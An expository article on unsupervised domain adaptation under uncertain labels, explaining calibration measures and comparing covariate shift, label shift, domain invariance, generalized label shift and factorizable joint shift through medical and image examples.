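# Why the standard assumptions of domain adaptation can fail when predictions must carry reliable uncertainty

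## Predicting with probabilities when the population changes

Unsupervised domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning in which a model is trained on data from one population, the source, for use in another, the target. The source data include inputs and their labels (the right answers), while the target data include only inputs. The usual aim is for a high share of the model's best guesses in the target to be correct. Getting its probabilities right as well is harder, but it matters because people often act on the probability rather than the best guess.

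*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a standard example, two hospitals with different patients. For instance, an oncology centre might train a model to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from ultrasound measurements and the patient's record, using patients whose pathology results it has. A regional hospital wants to use the model, and has scans but no pathology results yet. Patients can differ greatly between such hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56.

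The input $X$ consists of the measurements and the record, and the label $Y$ is either malignant or benign. The source has probability distribution $P_S$ and the target has $P_T$. The training data are pairs $(x,y)$ from $P_S(X,Y)$, while the regional hospital contributes values of $x$ from $P_T(X)$. For each $x$, the model returns a list of probabilities $f(x)$, one per label, which add up to 1.

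### What a probability adds to a best guess

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.9 that her tumour is malignant, but the correct probability at the regional hospital is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, both probabilities lead to the answer "malignant", so the error does not affect accuracy. It can still change the best decision. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and sending the patient to a specialist who settles the diagnosis has a loss of 2. At 0.9, answering "malignant" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is lower than the loss from referral. At 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so referral is better. The error also changes the smallest set of labels that holds at least 90% of the probability, which is {malignant} at 0.9 and {malignant, benign} at 0.6.

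In practice, the cut-off for a decision is often far from 0.5, and inaccurate probabilities then change the yes/no decisions too. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of cardiovascular risk that separate high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2-2011, the better calibrated model, and 206 using NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk.

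The most common performance measure in medicine, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not detect this kind of error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Yet by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. Van Calster and colleagues describe this case in a 2023 paper and add that a change of place or time typically harms calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, more than it harms ranking.

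### The posterior, and two sources of doubt

A model should predict the posterior, $P(Y|X)$, which is the distribution of the label among members of a population who share the same input. If 30 of every 100 women at the regional hospital with these measurements have a malignant tumour, the posterior probability of malignancy there is 0.3. At the oncology centre it might be 0.5 for the same measurements, because family doctors send their most worrying patients there for reasons that are not recorded. The two posteriors, $P_S(Y|X)$ at the hospital and $P_T(Y|X)$ at the centre, can therefore differ.

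A label is deterministic when the input fixes it, so that the posterior is always 0 or 1. In *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, He, Yang and Wang (2022) classify recognizing digits and everyday objects as deterministic tasks, and estimating a person's age from a photograph as an uncertain one. Much of medical diagnosis is also uncertain. In a study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Some of that disagreement may come from the radiologists rather than the images, but a probability of 0 or 1 would overstate how much can be concluded from the images.

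If the posterior is 0.6, more training data will not push it towards 1. A further measurement such as a blood test might, but adding it to $X$ changes the posterior being estimated. Statisticians call the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the posterior exactly. It remains even when $X$ determines the label and there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Six cancers among 10 comparable patients give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.15, while 6,000 among 10,000 give the same estimate with a standard error of 0.005. A single output of 0.6 does not distinguish these cases. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review of brain imaging in Alzheimer's disease, notes that epistemic uncertainty may grow when the population changes. For example, if the regional hospital treats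 women much younger than any in the training data, the model has to extrapolate.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in a specified population. Checking it requires a group of patients. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, and that only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can match a single outcome. If ten patients each get a forecast of 0.7 and seven of them have the condition, the forecasts are calibrated for that group.

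With more than two labels the term covers several requirements of different strength.

- **Top-label calibration** concerns only the label with the highest probability. Among inputs whose highest probability is $c$, that label is correct a fraction $c$ of the time.
- **Class-wise calibration** takes each label separately: $P(Y=k \mid f_k(X)=q)=q$ for every label $k$ and every value $q$.
- **Full-vector calibration**, which many authors call canonical, requires the whole list to be right at once: $P(Y=k \mid f(X)=q)=q_k$ for every label $k$ and every list $q=(q_1,\dots,q_K)$.

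An invented example shows how they differ. The labels are benign, borderline and invasive, and the model produces four different lists, each for 100 patients.

| Stated probabilities (benign, borderline, invasive) | Benign | Borderline | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Top-label calibration holds because "benign" is right exactly as often as stated. Class-wise calibration holds too. The 200 patients with a stated 0.1 for "invasive" include 5 + 15 = 20 invasive tumours, and the 200 with a stated 0.2 include 40. Full-vector calibration fails in every row. A patient with the list (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has a 25% chance of an invasive tumour, not 20%, so a surgeon who operates above 22% would wrongly decide not to operate. Lane notes that full-vector calibration matters where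 a less likely outcome has severe consequences. It is also the hardest to verify, because few patients share the same complete list. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes canonical (full-vector) calibration errors as notoriously hard to estimate, and top-label calibration as the weakest notion in use.

Most experiments report the weak version, through the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by their highest probability and computes

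$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average stated confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads with five bins, three of which turn out to hold predictions:

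| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

Weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the nine predictions gives an ECE of 0.104. This value depends a good deal on the choice of bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of the two bins it borders. Larger samples reduce this dependence but don't eliminate it.

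A low ECE does not make a model useful either. Park and colleagues recall the old example of a forecaster that ignores the input and always returns the base rate. At the oncology centres it would give every patient 0.74 for benign and 0.26 for malignant, be right 74% of the time, and have an ECE of zero. At the other hospitals, where 90% of tumours are benign, the same forecaster would have an ECE of 0.16. Calibration depends on both the model and the population, so Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, expects a classifier calibrated for one distribution to be miscalibrated on others.

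Trained models can lose far more calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) calibrated an image classifier on photographs to an expected calibration error of 1.5%, but its error was 55.8% on sketches of the same kinds of object.

The direction of the error is hard to guess from disease rates alone. Researchers built a model of coronary artery disease at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that the model's predictions in Innsbruck were too high and too extreme, although the higher disease rate there would suggest they'd be too low.

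A model that is poorly calibrated in a new hospital may have been poorly calibrated before the move, so its poor calibration there doesn't prove that the move caused it. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* (2026) reports two versions of a surgical model, each trained on a different hospital database and tested on both. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. The slopes were already well below 1 on the home databases, at 0.35 and 0.40, and were 0.28 and 0.49 after the swap.

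### Negative log-likelihood and prediction sets

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the whole predicted distribution for each case as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so lower is better. If a tumour is malignant, forecasting a 0.9 probability of malignancy scores 0.105 and forecasting 0.6 scores 0.511. If it is benign, the same forecasts score 2.303 and 0.916. When the posterior probability of malignancy is 0.6, forecasting 0.9 scores 0.984 on average and forecasting 0.6 scores 0.673. The average is always lowest when the prediction equals the posterior, so 0.673 is the minimum here. This minimum is aleatoric uncertainty, which better modelling cannot remove. Unlike ECE, NLL also penalises the base-rate forecaster for ignoring the input.

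For a numerical label, He and colleagues have the model predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and use

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\left[\frac{(Y-\mu(X))^2}{2\sigma(X)^2}+\log\bigl(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma(X)\bigr)\right].$$

When the true value lies 2 units from the predicted mean, $\sigma=1$ scores 2.92 and $\sigma=2$ scores 2.11. When the mean is exactly right, $\sigma=1$ scores 0.92 and $\sigma=2$ scores 1.61. The predictions in each pair differ only in their stated uncertainty.

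A prediction set gives a list of labels in place of a probability. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the true label. If the sets for 100 patients include the right diagnosis 90 times, coverage is 90%. Listing every possible label gives 100% coverage but no information, so coverage means little without the size of the sets. Coverage also depends on the population. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) tests several eye-disease models on scans from other sites. In the worst case, sets built from source data alone contained the true label 75.4% of the time, with an average of 1.04 labels per set. Recalibrating with labels for 10% of the target data raised coverage to 95.4%, but the sets grew to an average of 1.91 labels, and only about a fifth of them still named a single disease. Under a milder shift,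 coverage was above 91% without any target labels.

All of these checks need true labels from the target, and in unsupervised domain adaptation those are missing.

### Importance weights, and why inputs are not enough

One quantity would make up for the missing labels if anyone knew it. The importance weight of an input-label pair is

$$W(x,y)=\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}.$$

A weight of 0.4 means that such patients are 0.4 times as common in the target as in the source. For any quantity $h$, the average over the target equals a weighted average over the source: $\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[h(X,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[W(X,Y)\,h(X,Y)]$. With the right weights, we would therefore need only the oncology centre's records to compute the NLL at the regional hospital or to train a model for that hospital.

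Reweighting works only if every pair $(x,y)$ that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, so that $P_T(x,y)>0$ implies $P_S(x,y)>0$. This support condition fails if the oncology centre never treats pregnant women and the regional hospital does, because no reweighting can supply the missing patients. Very large weights cause trouble even when the condition holds, since one record with a weight of 50 counts as fifty patients. Park and colleagues, who weight only inputs, therefore assume that the ratio $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ stays below a fixed bound.

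The regional hospital has no labels from which to compute $W$, and many different weights are consistent with its inputs. In a simplified example, the only input is whether the tumour is large or small, and the oncology centre and the regional hospital each have 1,000 patients. At the regional hospital, 216 patients have large tumours and 784 have small ones. Two explanations fit those counts exactly.

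| Patients | Source | Target if only the share of cancers changed | Target if only the mix of sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, malignant | 180 | 72 (weight 0.4) | 130 (weight 0.72) |
| Large, benign | 120 | 144 (weight 1.2) | 86 (weight 0.72) |
| Small, malignant | 70 | 28 (weight 0.4) | 78 (weight 1.12) |
| Small, benign | 630 | 756 (weight 1.2) | 706 (weight 1.12) |

If only the share of cancers changed, 100 of the 1,000 women have cancer and a large tumour is malignant with probability 0.33. If only the mix of sizes changed, 208 have cancer and the probability is 0.60. The best guess for a large tumour is therefore benign in the first case and malignant in the second. More scans would give a more precise estimate of the share of large tumours, but they would not help choose between the two columns, because every input frequency is the same in both.

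Whoever adapts the model must therefore use knowledge of the disease, the referral system or the scanners to make an assumption about what stays the same. The table's two explanations are the classic assumptions, label shift and covariate shift. Domain invariance, generalized label shift and factorizable joint shift are later alternatives. Picking one is not always enough. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) recounts a proof by Ben-David and colleagues that covariate shift alone is not sufficient for successful adaptation.

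## The five assumptions, how they nest, and why deterministic labels hide their differences

The five standard assumptions are no shift, covariate shift, label shift, domain invariance and generalized label shift (GLS). They differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels they hold fixed. Many definitions also require another part to change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), for instance, defines a case as covariate shift only if the distribution of inputs differs. Without this requirement, the assumptions are easier to compare, because no shift is then a special case of the other four.

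### What each assumption holds fixed

No shift means that the two populations have the same joint distribution, $P_S(X,Y)=P_T(X,Y)$. This is reasonable when the oncology centre randomly splits its own records into training and test halves, but not when the populations are those of the centre and the regional hospital and their cancer rates differ as much as those in the 17-centre study of ovarian tumours.

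Covariate shift allows the distribution of inputs to change but keeps the posterior the same, so that $P_S(Y\mid X=x)=P_T(Y\mid X=x)$ for every input $x$. When the centre's patients are a selection from the whole region, whether this holds often depends on how they were selected. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) shows that selection produces covariate shift exactly when it is independent of the label among people with the same recorded input. A centre that accepts every woman whose tumour measures over 5 cm, and a random one in five of the others, meets this condition as long as $X$ includes tumour size. Referrals based on a family doctor's unrecorded worries, as in the earlier example, do not meet it. Suppose 30% of the region's women with certain measurements have a malignant tumour, and doctors refer 70% of the women with malignant tumours and 30%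 of the others. For every 100 women with these measurements in the region, the centre then sees 21 malignant and 21 benign tumours, so its posterior probability of malignancy is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs within each label keep their distribution: $P_S(X\mid Y=y)=P_T(X\mid Y=y)$ for every label $y$. The referral rates above would produce label shift if they were 70% and 30% regardless of the measurements. Label shift is also plausible for handwritten digits from two post offices if one handles more postcodes containing a 7 but people in both areas write their 7s alike. It is implausible when a model trained on computer-generated images has to work on photographs. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, point out that these two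 sets of images do not overlap at all.

Domain invariance and GLS are assumptions about features $Z=g(X)$, which are functions of the input, such as the output of a neural network layer. Features are sufficient if they retain all the information in the input about the label, meaning that $P(Y\mid Z=g(x))=P(Y\mid X=x)$ in each population.

Domain invariance holds if there are sufficient features $Z$ with $P_S(Z,Y)=P_T(Z,Y)$. He et al. give the example of moving from MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, to a coloured version, where features that ignore colour remove the difference. But if two hospitals have different cancer rates, no features can achieve domain invariance between them, because the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ determines the label proportions.

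GLS removes that restriction. It holds if there are sufficient features whose distribution within each label is the same in both domains, $P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who proposed GLS, suggest a digit's contour as one such feature. The outline of a 4 may look much the same in MNIST and in USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, even though the images differ, and the share of 4s can differ too. GLS is doubtful if the regional hospital catches cancers earlier, because its malignant tumours will be smaller. Size helps to tell malignant from benign, so sufficient features must reflect it.

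The original definition of GLS does not include sufficiency. Tachet des Combes and colleagues treat GLS as a property of a particular feature map, and they note that a constant map, which gives every input the same value, always has it. Luo and Ren (2024) use the same definition in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*. The definition from He and colleagues adds sufficiency, and Tasche describes it as narrower. Without sufficiency, a constant map satisfies GLS for every pair of populations, so assuming that some feature map satisfies GLS would rule nothing out. GLS below always includes sufficiency.

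### Factorizable joint shift

He and colleagues proposed a wider assumption, factorizable joint shift (FJS), for cases in which the input and the label both affect who ends up in the data. It holds if the importance weight of an input-label pair splits into a factor for the input and a factor for the label:

$$W(x,y)=\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}=u(x)\,v(y).$$

For example, a tumour registry might keep the records of all volunteers with malignant tumours and a quarter of those with benign ones, and women over 60 might be twice as likely as younger women to volunteer, regardless of diagnosis. A woman's chance of being in the registry is then an age factor times a diagnosis factor, so FJS holds between the registry and the population. FJS would fail if older women were more likely to volunteer only when they had cancer, because no single age factor would then fit both diagnoses.

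The factor $u(x)$ has no effect on the posterior. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

$$P_T(y\mid x)=\frac{u(x)\,v(y)\,P_S(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}u(x)\,v(y')\,P_S(x,y')}=\frac{v(y)\,P_S(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}v(y')\,P_S(y'\mid x)}.$$

With two labels, this means the odds of malignant to benign change by the same factor at every input. That factor is 1/4 from the registry to the population, so a probability of 0.5 in the registry (odds of 1) becomes 0.2 in the population, and 0.8 becomes 0.5.

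He et al. describe FJS as a case where the bias in the inputs and the bias in the labels are statistically independent. Tasche disagrees and compares the factorization to the separation of variables in differential equations. Tasche also calls FJS "scaled density ratios" shift. The ratio of an input's density among malignant tumours to its density among benign tumours can change between the populations, but only by a factor that is the same for every input.

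He and colleagues also worked out the two factors for the older assumptions. The table adds no shift and the effect on the posterior.

| Assumption | $u(x)$ | $v(y)$ | Posterior in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | $1$ | $1$ | unchanged |
| Covariate shift | $\dfrac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$ | $1$ | unchanged |
| Label shift | $1$ | $\dfrac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$ | reweighted by the change in label proportions |
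| Domain invariance | $\dfrac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$ | $1$ | unchanged |
| GLS | $\dfrac{P_T(X=x\mid Z=g(x))}{P_S(X=x\mid Z=g(x))}$ | $\dfrac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$ | reweighted by the change in label proportions |

The factors are unique only up to a constant, since doubling $u$ and halving $v$ gives the same weights. Under label shift and GLS, $v(y)$ gives the change in label proportions, but this is not true in general. In the earlier example with large and small tumours, covariate shift reduced the number of cancers per 1,000 women from 250 to 208, although $v(y)=1$ for both labels.

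### How the assumptions nest

Domain invariance implies covariate shift. If $g$ gives sufficient features with the same joint distribution in both populations, then for every input $x$

$$P_S(Y\mid X=x)=P_S(Y\mid Z=g(x))=P_T(Y\mid Z=g(x))=P_T(Y\mid X=x).$$

The outer equalities hold because the features are sufficient, and the middle one holds because $Z$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in the source and target. Tasche observes that the proof needs this shared joint distribution only for the middle equality. The distribution of the features could differ in the target and covariate shift would still follow, so domain invariance is a stricter assumption than covariate shift.

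Domain invariance also implies GLS, since equal joint distributions of $Z$ and $Y$ give equal distributions of $Z$ within each label. Conversely, GLS and equal label proportions together imply domain invariance, because $P(Z,Y)=P(Z\mid Y)\,P(Y)$. Label shift is the special case of GLS in which the features are the whole input.

All of these are special cases of FJS. For GLS, write $z=g(x)$. Sufficiency allows $P(y\mid z)$ to replace $P(y\mid x)$ in both populations, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

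$$W(x,y)=\frac{P_T(x)\,P_T(y\mid z)}{P_S(x)\,P_S(y\mid z)}=\frac{P_T(x)/P_T(z)}{P_S(x)/P_S(z)}\cdot\frac{P_T(z\mid y)\,P_T(y)}{P_S(z\mid y)\,P_S(y)}.$$

GLS makes $P_T(z\mid y)$ and $P_S(z\mid y)$ equal, so they cancel. The remaining factor for the input is the one in the table, because $P(x)/P(z)=P(x\mid z)$. The proof requires sufficiency, since otherwise a constant feature would turn every shift into FJS. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends these results from classes to numerical labels and shows that any FJS amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

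FJS still excludes many shifts. Suppose a population of 1,000 women has 300 large tumours and 250 malignant ones, with 180 that are both. A second population has the same totals, but only 150 tumours are both large and malignant. The odds of malignancy fall from 1.5 to 1 for large tumours and rise from 0.11 to 0.17 for small ones, so no common factor fits. Tasche (2022) proves for two labels that FJS fails whenever the relation between input and label changes but their separate distributions stay the same.

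*A generalized approach to label shift* describes another wide class, sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few of the inputs can change together in any way, while the distribution of the remaining inputs given the label and those few stays the same. For instance, the joint distribution of disease and age might change while the distribution of ultrasound measurements stays the same for patients of a given age and diagnosis. The importance weight then depends on both age and disease, and does not have to factor into a separate term for each.

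Luo and Ren prove that when label proportions differ between two populations, features cannot have both the same overall distribution in the two populations and the same distribution within each label, provided that no label's feature distribution is a combination of the others. Suppose that an irregular outline appears in 80% of malignant and 20% of benign tumours at two hospitals. If 26% of tumours are malignant at the first hospital and 10% at the second, 35.6% of tumours at the first and 26% at the second have an irregular outline. Features that distinguish the diagnoses but have the same overall distribution at both hospitals must therefore be distributed differently between the hospitals for at least one diagnosis.

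### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Knowing whether the input causes the label or the reverse can help in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) considers one cause and one effect, and assumes that the mechanism turning the cause into the effect is independent of the distribution of the cause. If the input is the cause, the mechanism is $P(Y\mid X)$, and a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect $P(Y\mid X)$ to change. The result is covariate shift. The paper's example is predicting splicing, a step in how cells read genes, from genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but evolution may have left the basic splicing mechanism unchanged.

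If the label causes the input, the mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, which suggests label shift. For example, a person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so recognizing the digit means inferring a cause from its effect. The posterior probability of a 7 then depends on how common 7s are. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the general rule that conditional distributions should stay the same only in the causal direction. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers used in practice predict causes from effects, so the causal argument for covariate shift does not apply to them.

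Some cases are less obvious, such as the motor insurer in Tasche's 2026 paper, which predicts next year's claims from the type of vehicle and the policyholder's age and region. The insurer could assume covariate shift, meaning that claims for a given kind of policyholder stay the same, or label shift, meaning that the mix of policyholders behind each size of claim stays the same. The causal rule favours covariate shift, since age and vehicle affect accidents and not the other way round.

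Medical inputs often include both causes and effects, as in an example from von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*. They consider a disease with risk factors $X_C$, such as smoking, and symptoms $X_E$. If the symptoms depend on the risk factors only through the disease, the posterior is

$$P(Y=y\mid X_C,X_E)=\frac{P(y\mid X_C)\,P(X_E\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid X_C)\,P(X_E\mid y')}.$$

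A move to another region may change only how common the risk factors are. Nothing in the formula then changes, so covariate shift holds even though some of the inputs are effects. The assumption generally fails if the move also directly affects the symptoms or how doctors measure them. Suppose a patient's risk factors give a probability of cancer of 0.5, and the source hospital's scanner shows a dark patch in 80% of malignant and 20% of benign tumours. A patch raises the probability to 0.8. If the target hospital's scanner shows a patch in 40% of benign tumours, the same finding raises it only to 0.67.

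The causal argument has other limits. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the cause and the effect. They refer to Amos Storkey's work on situations in which the distribution of the cause and the mechanism both change. This can happen when people are selected on something that cause and effect both influence, such as hospital admission, if smokers and people with lung disease are each more likely to be admitted. It can also happen when the populations differ in something that influences both cause and effect. A region with more smokers may also have dirtier air, and if the model has no data on air quality, the same smoking history will go with a higher risk there.

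### Why deterministic labels hide the differences

Much of the theory of domain adaptation concerns tasks in which the input completely determines the label. Luo and Ren note that work on covariate shift usually writes $Y=f(X)$, where $f$ is a labelling function. He et al. prove two theorems showing that several of the assumptions become equivalent or nearly equivalent in this case.

*If labels are deterministic and the label proportions are equal, covariate shift implies domain invariance.* For the proof, use the labelling function itself as the feature map, so that $Z=f(X)$. This feature is sufficient because it is the label. Covariate shift ensures that $f$ is the same in both populations. Since $Z$ always equals $Y$, the joint distribution is

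$$P_S(Z=z,Y=y)=P_S(Y=y)\,\mathbf{1}[z=y]=P_T(Y=y)\,\mathbf{1}[z=y]=P_T(Z=z,Y=y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z=y]$ is 1 if $z=y$ and 0 otherwise. The middle equality uses the equal label proportions.

*If labels are deterministic, FJS implies GLS.* The proof again uses the feature $Z=f(X)$. Among inputs with label $y$, this feature always equals $y$ in both the source and the target, so its distribution given the label is the same in the two domains.

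The second proof requires only that both populations share a labelling function, not the factorization. The support condition guarantees a shared function, because a pair $(x,y)$ with $y\neq f(x)$ that never occurs in the source cannot occur in the target either. The posterior is therefore the same 0 or 1 in both populations, so covariate shift holds and FJS follows. Thus, when labels are deterministic and the source covers the target, covariate shift, GLS and FJS all hold, and domain invariance holds exactly when the label proportions match. Only label shift still restricts the inputs. For example, it fails if people in the target write their 7s differently.

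If a method based on GLS does well on digits or everyday objects, that is little reason to think GLS will hold for a medical diagnosis, because GLS could hardly have failed on tasks with deterministic labels.

He and colleagues conclude that domain invariance and GLS are quite safe assumptions for deterministic tasks. This is true in the sense that suitable features exist. But both proofs use the correct answer, $f$, as the feature, and anyone who could compute $f$ for the target would not need adaptation. Training has to find features without target labels, and neither proof shows that it will find $f$ or anything equivalent.

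Learned features can also make a deterministic label uncertain. Suppose a network gives the same feature value to 90 images of a 7 and 10 images of a 1 in the source. The probability of a 7 given that value is then 0.9 in the source, but it can be different in the target. Because the network calculates its probabilities from the features, they may not transfer even when every image has a definite label.

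### What changes when labels are uncertain

With two labels and some uncertain inputs, covariate shift and GLS are no longer compatible unless both domains have the same label proportions. Covariate shift keeps the label odds at each input unchanged, while GLS multiplies them by the ratio of the two label weights. At an uncertain input, these odds are neither zero nor infinite, so both assumptions can hold only if the weights are equal. The label proportions then match across domains, and domain invariance holds.

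Equal label proportions do not guarantee domain invariance, though. The exact condition concerns the posterior as a random quantity. For $K$ possible labels, let

$$\eta(x)=\bigl(P(Y=1\mid X=x),\dots,P(Y=K\mid X=x)\bigr)$$

be the list of posterior probabilities at input $x$, which under covariate shift is the same in both populations. Drawing an input at random gives a random list $\eta(X)$. *Under covariate shift, domain invariance holds exactly when $\eta(X)$ has the same distribution in the source and the target.*

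Suppose first that the distributions are equal, and use $Z=\eta(X)$ as the feature. It is sufficient, because inputs that share a list $q$ have label $k$ with probability $q_k$, and this is also the posterior at each of them. For any set $A$ of lists,

$$P(Z\in A,\;Y=k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[\eta(X)\in A]\;\eta_k(X)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of $\eta(X)$, so the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ is the same in both populations, which is domain invariance.

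Now suppose that domain invariance holds for some features $Z=g(X)$. By sufficiency, the posterior at $x$ depends only on $g(x)$, so $\eta(X)=r(Z)$, where $r(z)$ is the vector of label probabilities given $Z=z$. The joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ is the same in both populations, so the distribution of $Z$ and the function $r$ are also the same. Therefore $\eta(X)=r(Z)$ has the same distribution in both populations.

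When labels are deterministic, each list of label probabilities $\eta(X)$ contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the label proportions determine its distribution. The condition then reduces to the one in the theorem on covariate shift and domain invariance. When labels are uncertain, the two populations must also contain the same proportions of easy and difficult cases. The highest achievable accuracy and the lowest achievable NLL must be equal in both, because each is an average of a function of $\eta(X)$.

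For estimating age from photographs, He and colleagues question whether invariant features exist. Such features can exist even when ages are hard to guess. For example, if the target photographs differ only in a tint unrelated to age, features that ignore the tint satisfy domain invariance. Invariance becomes a problem if the target has more photographs in which the age is unclear.

In an invented example, the label is whether a person is over 30, and each population has 1,000 photographs, some sharp and the rest blurred. Each person in a sharp photograph looks either older or younger than 30.

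| Photographs | Probability of being over 30 | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, looks older | 0.9 | 400 | 200 |
| Sharp, looks younger | 0.1 | 400 | 200 |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 200 | 600 |

Covariate shift holds because the middle column applies to both populations. The label proportions are also equal, with 500 people over 30 in each. But the posterior is 0.5 for a fifth of the source and three-fifths of the target, so domain invariance fails. With any sufficient features, the highest achievable accuracy is 82% in the source and 66% in the target, and the lowest achievable NLL is 0.40 and 0.55, respectively.

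Features can appear sufficient when they are not. Suppose a network learns a feature with two values, "older" and "younger". It classifies sharp photographs by how the person looks and splits blurred ones evenly by something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the background. Each value then covers 500 photographs in each population, so comparing the features shows no shift. But in the source, 410 of the 500 people in the "older" group are over 30, a probability of 0.82, while in the target 330 of the 500 are, a probability of 0.66.

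Covariate shift therefore holds for the photographs but not for the feature. Luo and Ren write that features preserve an unchanged posterior only if the map from inputs to features is one-to-one. Sufficient features are enough, but this feature is not sufficient because it merges sharp photographs with blurred ones. A model that learns its probabilities from the source would classify 66% of the target photographs correctly, which is as accurate as any model can be there, but its confidence would be 82%.

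## Covariate shift: an unchanged posterior does not guarantee calibrated predictions

Under covariate shift, a model that predicts the posterior exactly needs no correction. If $f(x)=\eta(x)$ for every input, then for any distribution of target inputs

$$P_T(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\eta_k(X)\mid \eta(X)=q]=q_k,$$

so the model has full-vector calibration in the target, and no other model has a lower average NLL there. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, note that a classifier able to learn the true relationship would be calibrated in both populations. They nevertheless found that classifiers easily lose their calibration when only the inputs shift. The explanation is that a model can be calibrated in the source without predicting the posterior.

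### Two groups that share a prediction

Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability of malignancy to every patient in two groups. The true probability is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the groups are equally common in the source, 70% of patients there have a malignant tumour (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), so the model is perfectly calibrated. In a target with 10% of patients in group A and 90% in group B, 62% have one (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6). The ECE rises from 0 to 0.08, although the posterior in each group is unchanged.

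Decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 don't change, because "malignant" is the best guess for both groups. Accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, but no classifier could do better on this target. Decisions at other cut-offs can be worse. For example, a doctor who refers patients to a specialist when the probability is below 0.65 should refer group B, but would not if they relied on the model's 0.7. The model's average NLL on the target is 0.679, compared with 0.664 for a model that gives everyone 0.62 and 0.656 for one that gives each group its true probability.

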